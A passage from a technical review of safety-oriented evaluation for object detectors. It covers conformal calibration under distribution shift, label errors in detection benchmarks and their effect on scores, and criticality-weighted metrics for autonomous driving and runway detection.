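A developer therefore has to fix the margin first and then measure coverage again on the generalisation and robustness sets, without recalibrating on them. The developer can also calibrate for new airports by treating each airport as one case. This means reserving some airports for calibration, taking one random image from each, and calculating the margin from those images. The guarantee then applies to a random image from a new airport, if the new airport is drawn in the same way as the reserved ones. With 39 reserved airports, the developer would use the 36th smallest margin, and coverage would vary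 between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. LARD 2.0 has only about 130 training airports, so reserving many more would leave too few for training.

### Methods that adapt to a shift

A developer who knows how operating conditions differ from the calibration set can correct for the difference by weighting the calibration cases. Suppose 10 percent of calibration images show fog, but half of the images in operation will. Each foggy calibration image then counts nine times as much as a clear one, and the developer takes the margin that covers 90 percent of the total weight.

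*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the exact rule, which also gives the new case a weight and, as a precaution, places it at an infinitely large margin. If a system will operate only in fog and the calibration set has just 8 foggy images, each image carries one ninth of the weight and the new case carries the remaining ninth. The 8 images together reach 88.9 percent, below the required 90 percent, so the margin is infinite and the box has to fill the image. A ninth foggy image would make the margin finite, but still very unreliable.

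*KMM-CP* (2026) explains the two main conditions for weighting. The relation between the image and the true answer must stay the same, and every kind of input in operation must also be possible in the calibration data. For example, weighting cannot adjust a margin for fog if all the calibration images are clear. The developer also has to estimate the weights, which is difficult for images because they differ in so many ways at once. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) learns weights using unlabelled data from the new condition. This could help with landing, where foggy video is easier to obtain than accurate labels for it.

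*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes giving recent calibration cases more weight when conditions change gradually, such as when a camera lens gets dirtier. This needs a steady supply of new labels. An airline might obtain them after each landing by using the recorded flight path to calculate where the runway was in each image.

Calibrating separately for each condition is simpler, but Taylor and colleagues found that their methods for recognising weather from camera images did not reliably identify fog. An aircraft could use the airport's visibility report instead, although visibility along the approach may differ.

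They also propose a rule that needs no weather label and makes the cost of false alarms explicit. The developer states how many false alarms, λ, are acceptable to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and discarding it costs λp. The system therefore keeps the box if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the rule keeps every box whose probability p of being real is at least 10 percent. A second model estimates p from the detector's internal outputs. The rule has no guarantee of its own, because p may be miscalibrated in fog. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a guarantee by applying conformal risk control to λ in each condition.

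## How wrong labels and harm-blind scores distort the results

Nearly every score described so far compares the detector's boxes with labels and gives each object the same weight. But labels can be wrong, and some misses are far more dangerous than others. Both problems affect all three test sets.

### Label errors in common benchmarks

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (September 2026) re-annotated images from COCO, PASCAL VOC, Cityscapes and KITTI. Annotators marked every possible object with a point, and in later rounds they saw the existing points and added missing ones. Others drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people chose its class. The number of labelled objects rose by 5 percent on Cityscapes, 9 percent on PASCAL VOC, 40 percent on COCO and 60 percent on KITTI.

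The table shows the errors in the original labels as a percentage of the number of original labels. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels high, and the annotators largely agreed on their class.

| Dataset | Missing, all | Missing, clear | Badly placed, all | Badly placed, clear | Wrong class, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1 | 7.3 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| KITTI | 57.4 | 2.4 | 18.1 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
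| PASCAL VOC | 11.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Most of the objects missing from the labels are small, partly hidden or in dense groups. Some are missing by design, because KITTI marks "don't care" regions whose objects have no individual labels, and COCO sometimes labels a group as a whole. Among clear objects, badly placed boxes are more common than missing ones in three of the four datasets. Badly placed boxes matter more for a landing system than for a system that only has to detect that an object is there.

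The new labels are also incomplete. Experts who checked a sample found that the new labels missed 4 to 12 percent of visible objects, depending on the dataset, compared with 11 to 42 percent for the original labels.

In a smaller study, *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers re-annotated 97 KITTI images. They removed 41 of the 566 original boxes, adjusted 494 of the 525 they kept, and added 430 new ones, for a total of 955. All but five of the new boxes were around cars, mostly distant or partly hidden ones.

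The original boxes had an average IoU of 0.847 with the corrected ones. A detector that matched the corrected boxes perfectly would therefore fail the IoU thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 on many objects when scored against the original boxes. A detector trained on KITTI fitted the corrected boxes slightly better than the original boxes did, with an average IoU of 0.869. Random errors in the training labels probably cancelled out to some extent.

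### How corrected labels change the scores

The larger study tested six detectors on the original and new labels. The first three in the table accept class names as text. The table shows mAP averaged over IoU thresholds and multiplied by 100, with the score on the original labels first.

| Detector | COCO | Cityscapes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 → 52.1 | 34.2 → 43.8 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
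| YOLOv8-World v2 | 44.5 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 19.9 → 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 → 28.6 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 9.3 → 9.6 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 → 47.2 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 78.5 → 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 → 47.8 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 74.7 → 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 → 43.1 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 65.3 → 26.7 |

The rankings were largely stable on COCO, where only models ranked next to each other swapped places, but not on KITTI, where Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first. On Cityscapes, it rose from fourth to second, and RT-DETR-L fell from first to third. The study still describes the rankings as largely stable.

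The last three detectors had learned from KITTI's original labels, including their omissions. Missing objects alone probably don't explain why their scores fell so far. If RT-DETR-L had found none of the added objects, and these were spread evenly over the classes, its score would have dropped to about 49, not 27.3. Differences in how the two sets of annotators placed boxes or chose classes probably explain part of the rest of the drop.

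### A missing label looks like an overconfident error

Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, and 90 of them are on real objects, so the detector is calibrated. If the annotators overlooked 10 of those 90 objects, the evaluator counts only 80 boxes as correct. The calibration error (D-ECE) rises from 0 to 0.1 and the average Brier score from 0.09 to 0.17, although the detector has not changed. A single box with a confidence of 0.95 on an unlabelled pedestrian adds 0.90 to the sum of squared errors, instead of the 0.0025 it would add if the pedestrian were labelled.

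A calibration set with the same omissions makes this worse, because the developer would lower the scores from 0.9 to 0.8. That would make a calibrated detector underconfident, but a test set with the same omissions would show perfect calibration. Labelling errors can also affect box margins. If annotators consistently cut off the last 3 pixels of the runway, a conformal margin can reach its coverage target on those labels and still miss part of the real runway.

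Confident false positives are therefore worth checking by hand. The researchers ranked Grounding DINO's false positives by confidence and flagged those above the best cut-off. Of the flagged boxes, 38 percent on COCO and 57 percent on KITTI pointed to a label error. This simple ranking worked better than three methods designed to find label errors, but it found only 51 percent of the errors on COCO and 62 percent on KITTI. A developer who compares several detectors should check the false positives of all of them, because correcting labels only where one detector disagrees favours that detector.

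This check can't find objects that both the annotators and the detector missed. Suppose 100 pedestrians are present and the annotators label 90. If the detector finds 85 of those and none of the other 10, its measured recall is 94 percent, but its true recall is 85 percent. Shared misses are likely because small or hidden objects are hard for both people and detectors. These misses are probably more common in photographs of real fog, so a robustness set can make a detector look safer than it is.

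Letting a detector propose the boxes saves work, but annotators may leave its errors uncorrected. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues asked 120 people to correct a detector's boxes, and showed half of the people colours that indicated how uncertain each box's position was. Those who saw the colours produced slightly better boxes, with an average IoU of 0.890 against 0.883, and took 7 percent less time. They also changed fewer of the boxes marked as certain. In an uncertainty set, the developer needs to find wrong boxes that the detector is certain about. Annotators of a test set should therefore work without seeing the tested detector's boxes or uncertainty.

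### Ambiguous objects need more than one opinion

Some objects have no obvious label. Suppose 7 of 11 annotators call a blurred figure beside a bicycle a pedestrian and 4 call it a cyclist. A single label based on the majority would be "pedestrian", and a detector that gave this class a probability of 1 would get the best possible score. A soft label records the disagreement by giving "pedestrian" a probability of 0.64 and "cyclist" 0.36.

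The evaluator can compare a detector's class probabilities p with the soft label q using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ_k | p_k − q_k |

The distance is 0 if the detector outputs 0.64 and 0.36. It is 0.36 if the detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 1. For correctly located objects in COCO, the average distance ranged from 0.25 for Faster R-CNN to 0.75 for OWL-ViT. Across the detectors and datasets, average precision had almost no correlation with this kind of distance, so an accurate detector's outputs are not necessarily uncertain for the same objects that people are unsure about.

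Soft labels have limits too:

- Eleven answers give only a rough estimate. If 7 of 11 people choose "pedestrian", the share among all possible annotators could be anywhere from about 35 to 85 percent. The researchers collected 11 more answers for ambiguous objects.
- Suggestions influence people. Showing annotators a proposed class raised its share by about 17 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects. A statistical correction reduced this to 7 points.
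- Agreement isn't proof. Eleven people can all mistake a shadow for an object.

The study collected several opinions about class but not about box position, which would require several people to draw a box around each object independently. Someone developing a runway detector would benefit more from these extra boxes than from extra opinions about class. If careful annotators place the far edge of a hazy runway 4 pixels apart, their labels cannot show whether a detector is accurate to 1 pixel. Surveyed runway coordinates and the aircraft's recorded position can give a better label than any annotator, if both are precise enough.

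### Misses that count alike but differ in danger

Even with correct labels, mAP counts missing a pedestrian directly ahead the same as missing one in a distant crowd. Calibration measures don't distinguish these misses either, because they exclude both or penalise them equally.

Several researchers therefore weight objects by their criticality. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines criticality as how necessary it is to detect an object to avoid a dangerous situation. For example, a pedestrian crossing in front of the car has high criticality, while a vehicle behind the car driving the other way has low criticality.

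*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first presented in 2020, describes a KITTI scene in which a detector found five of nine objects (56 percent recall) with no false alarms (100 percent precision). Its safety score was still 0 because it missed a cyclist whom the car could have killed.

### Weighting by distance and collision risk

The simplest weight is 1 divided by the distance to the object, so a pedestrian at 10 metres counts four times as much as one at 40 metres. This ignores direction, so a car 5 metres behind and driving away counts eight times as much as one 40 metres ahead on a collision course.

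Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, also consider where the object is heading. They assume that the car and the object keep their current velocities, and calculate how close the two will come (r) and how long that will take (t). Together with the current distance d, this gives three values between 0 and 1:

κ_d = max(0, 1 − d²/D²), κ_r = max(0, 1 − r²/R²), κ_t = max(0, 1 − t²/T²)

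D, R and T are limits beyond which the value is 0. The object's weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

Suppose a car drives at 5 metres per second, with limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds. A pedestrian 10 metres away, whom the car will pass at a distance of 2 metres, has a weight of almost exactly 1. A pedestrian 40 metres away, whom it will pass at a distance of 18 metres, has a weight of 0.35. If a detector finds only the second pedestrian, its ordinary recall is 0.5, but its safety-weighted recall is 0.35 / 1.35, or 0.26.

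The full definition of this recall is

R_S = Σ_found κ′ / (Σ_found κ + Σ_missed κ)

where κ comes from the labels and κ′ from the detector's own estimates of position and speed. A detector that exaggerates danger can therefore raise its recall, though Ceccarelli and Montecchi cap it at 1. Their matching measure of precision penalises the exaggeration, as well as false alarms near the car's path. The area under the curve of the two is the critical average precision.

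They ranked nine detectors on nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of D, R and T. When a match required the centres of the two boxes to be within 0.5 metres, 567 combinations gave a different ranking from ordinary AP. When the limit was 4 metres, 1,425 did. But the published examples mostly show detectors with similar scores changing places. In one, the detector with the best AP led by 0.722 to 0.717 on AP but trailed by 0.7895 to 0.7903 on the weighted score. Differences this small may be due to chance. Also, a developer who could choose among 1,500 settings after the test might find one that favours a preferred detector.

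Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, add the harm that a collision would cause. Each object's weight is

W = C × I

where C is the criticality and I the severity of a collision, estimated from accident data. For a pedestrian, severity depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. One part of C depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

C_TTC = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

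This value is about 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. The final score gives the worst object 16 times the normal weight and the second-worst 4 times, so one dangerous miss still affects the score clearly even when there are many easy detections.

In one simulated accident, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Gamerdinger and colleagues, who simulated detection errors instead of using real detectors, found that safety scores and ordinary scores agreed in most scenarios. The safety score is therefore most useful for finding the scenarios where they disagree.

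### Measuring danger by the braking required

A weight between 0 and 1 has no physical meaning, so Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. If the object does not accelerate, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t))

where Δv is the speed at which the car approaches the object, R the distance between them and t the reaction time. At 10 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary object needs braking of 7.1 m/s² at 10 metres, close to an emergency stop, but only 1.1 m/s² at 50 metres. For a missed object, the score is the highest deceleration needed while the detector misses it. For a false alarm, it is the average deceleration multiplied by the duration, which gives the speed the car would lose for no reason.

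Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors on two driving datasets fell below the thresholds for critical errors. Scoring false alarms by the speed they would have caused a car to lose, instead of counting them, also changed how two systems ranked on nuScenes. AB3DMOT reported fewer non-existent cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its false alarms lasted longer and would have caused a larger total loss of speed (60,242 m/s against 39,955 m/s). On the second dataset, Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT had the smaller total loss.

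These results depend heavily on the rule for deciding which objects could collide with the car. The main rule ignores lanes and counts 98 percent of missed objects as possible collisions. About 90 percent of the missed cars it rated as critical on nuScenes were not in the car's path. A stricter rule counts only 2 percent of missed objects, but could overlook collisions caused by a later turn. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth inspecting, not for certifying a system.

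### Testing only the critical pedestrians

Restricting the test to dangerous cases avoids weights altogether. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, a paper written in 2022, define critical pedestrians as those who are clearly visible and within the car's stopping distance:

distance = v² / (2μg) + v × t + 6 m

At a speed v of 30 km/h, with a friction coefficient μ of 0.3 for a slippery road and a processing time t of 0.4 seconds, this is about 21 metres. The paper uses 22 metres, at which a pedestrian is about 190 pixels tall in the test images. The miss rate for the critical group F is then

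MR_F = missed pedestrians in F / all pedestrians in F

Feifel and colleagues trained four types of detector 11 times each. The table shows their average miss rates in percent, combined over nine confidence thresholds that allow from 0.01 to 1 false alarm per image. The last column counts only false alarms unrelated to any pedestrian, so a second or badly placed box around a real person does not count.

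| Detector type | Usual test | Critical pedestrians | Critical, unrelated false alarms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The best detector stayed the same, but FPN-ResNet-50 rose from last to second. Its lead over MDLA-UP-34 is within the variation between training runs in the middle column, but is clearer in the last column.

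With a low enough confidence threshold, 37 of the 44 trained detectors found all 348 critical pedestrians, and the other seven missed one each. Finding all 348 shows only that a detector's miss rate is below about 0.9 percent. The low thresholds also caused false alarms, and even the best detector drew an unrelated box in about every second image.

The restricted test has a serious gap because its critical group includes only "clearly visible" pedestrians, which would exclude a child stepping out from behind a parked car 10 metres ahead. A developer should add nearby, partly hidden pedestrians as a second group with its own miss rate. Restricting the test to large, visible objects does reduce the labelling problem, since only 2.4 percent of KITTI's labels were missing for clear objects, against 57.4 percent for all objects.

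The developer can also compute D-ECE separately for boxes within the stopping distance, where an overconfident error is most likely to cause harm.

### Whether weighted scores predict safer driving

Evidence that these scores lead to safer vehicles is limited. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors in a simulated self-driving car. The correlation with the number of collisions, ignoring the sign, was 0.903 for ordinary AP and 0.955 for AP weighted by inverse distance. But the weighted version predicted the overall driving score less well, because it favours cautious cars that complete less of their route. With only 16 detectors, the higher correlation with collisions may be due to chance.

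Using criticality while driving has also had mixed results. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) tested two detectors on ten short driving sequences. Discarding boxes with low criticality brought the planned path closer to the one planned from the labels. Keeping every highly critical box, whatever its confidence, did not bring the path closer, because many of those boxes were false alarms. But in one scene, this approach kept a low-confidence box around a real bus that the car would otherwise have ignored.

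### The objection that weights depend on the rest of the system

Whether a miss is dangerous depends on what the vehicle does next, a point that *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) makes about driving functions in general. For example, raising the speed from 30 to 50 km/h in the stopping-distance formula doubles the critical distance, from about 21 to 44 metres. Test results for a detector on the slower car may therefore not be relevant to the faster one.

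The problem is greatest for scores that use a particular planner, the program that chooses the vehicle's path. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores a detector by how much its errors change the planned path. This accounts for context automatically, but *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that the scores may change with the planner and are comparable only when the planner is the same. In the simulation by Schreier and colleagues, planner-based scores predicted collisions less well than ordinary AP, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.77 for AP. The simulation used only one planner, so another might give a different result.

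One reply is to define relevance without knowing the planner. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) starts from the minimum behaviour that any acceptable planner must show and allows for uncertainty, so it is more likely to include a harmless object than to leave out a dangerous one. This makes the critical group larger. If the group includes almost every object, as it did under the main collision rule of Kaul and colleagues, the score again gives little information about danger.

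The 2021 review suggests writing the assumptions as a contract between the detector and the planner. For example, the planner could guarantee that the car never exceeds 30 km/h in a certain area, and the detector's developer could then test how well it detects pedestrians within 22 metres. If the planner or the speed limit changes, the developer has to recalculate the group and repeat the test.

Weighting all objects equally is also an assumption, and a less plausible one, because the objects around a vehicle do not all endanger it equally. It is probably better to report ordinary recall together with the miss rate for a critical group, and to set the speed, braking and visibility limits before the test. A reader who rejects those limits can still use the ordinary recall.
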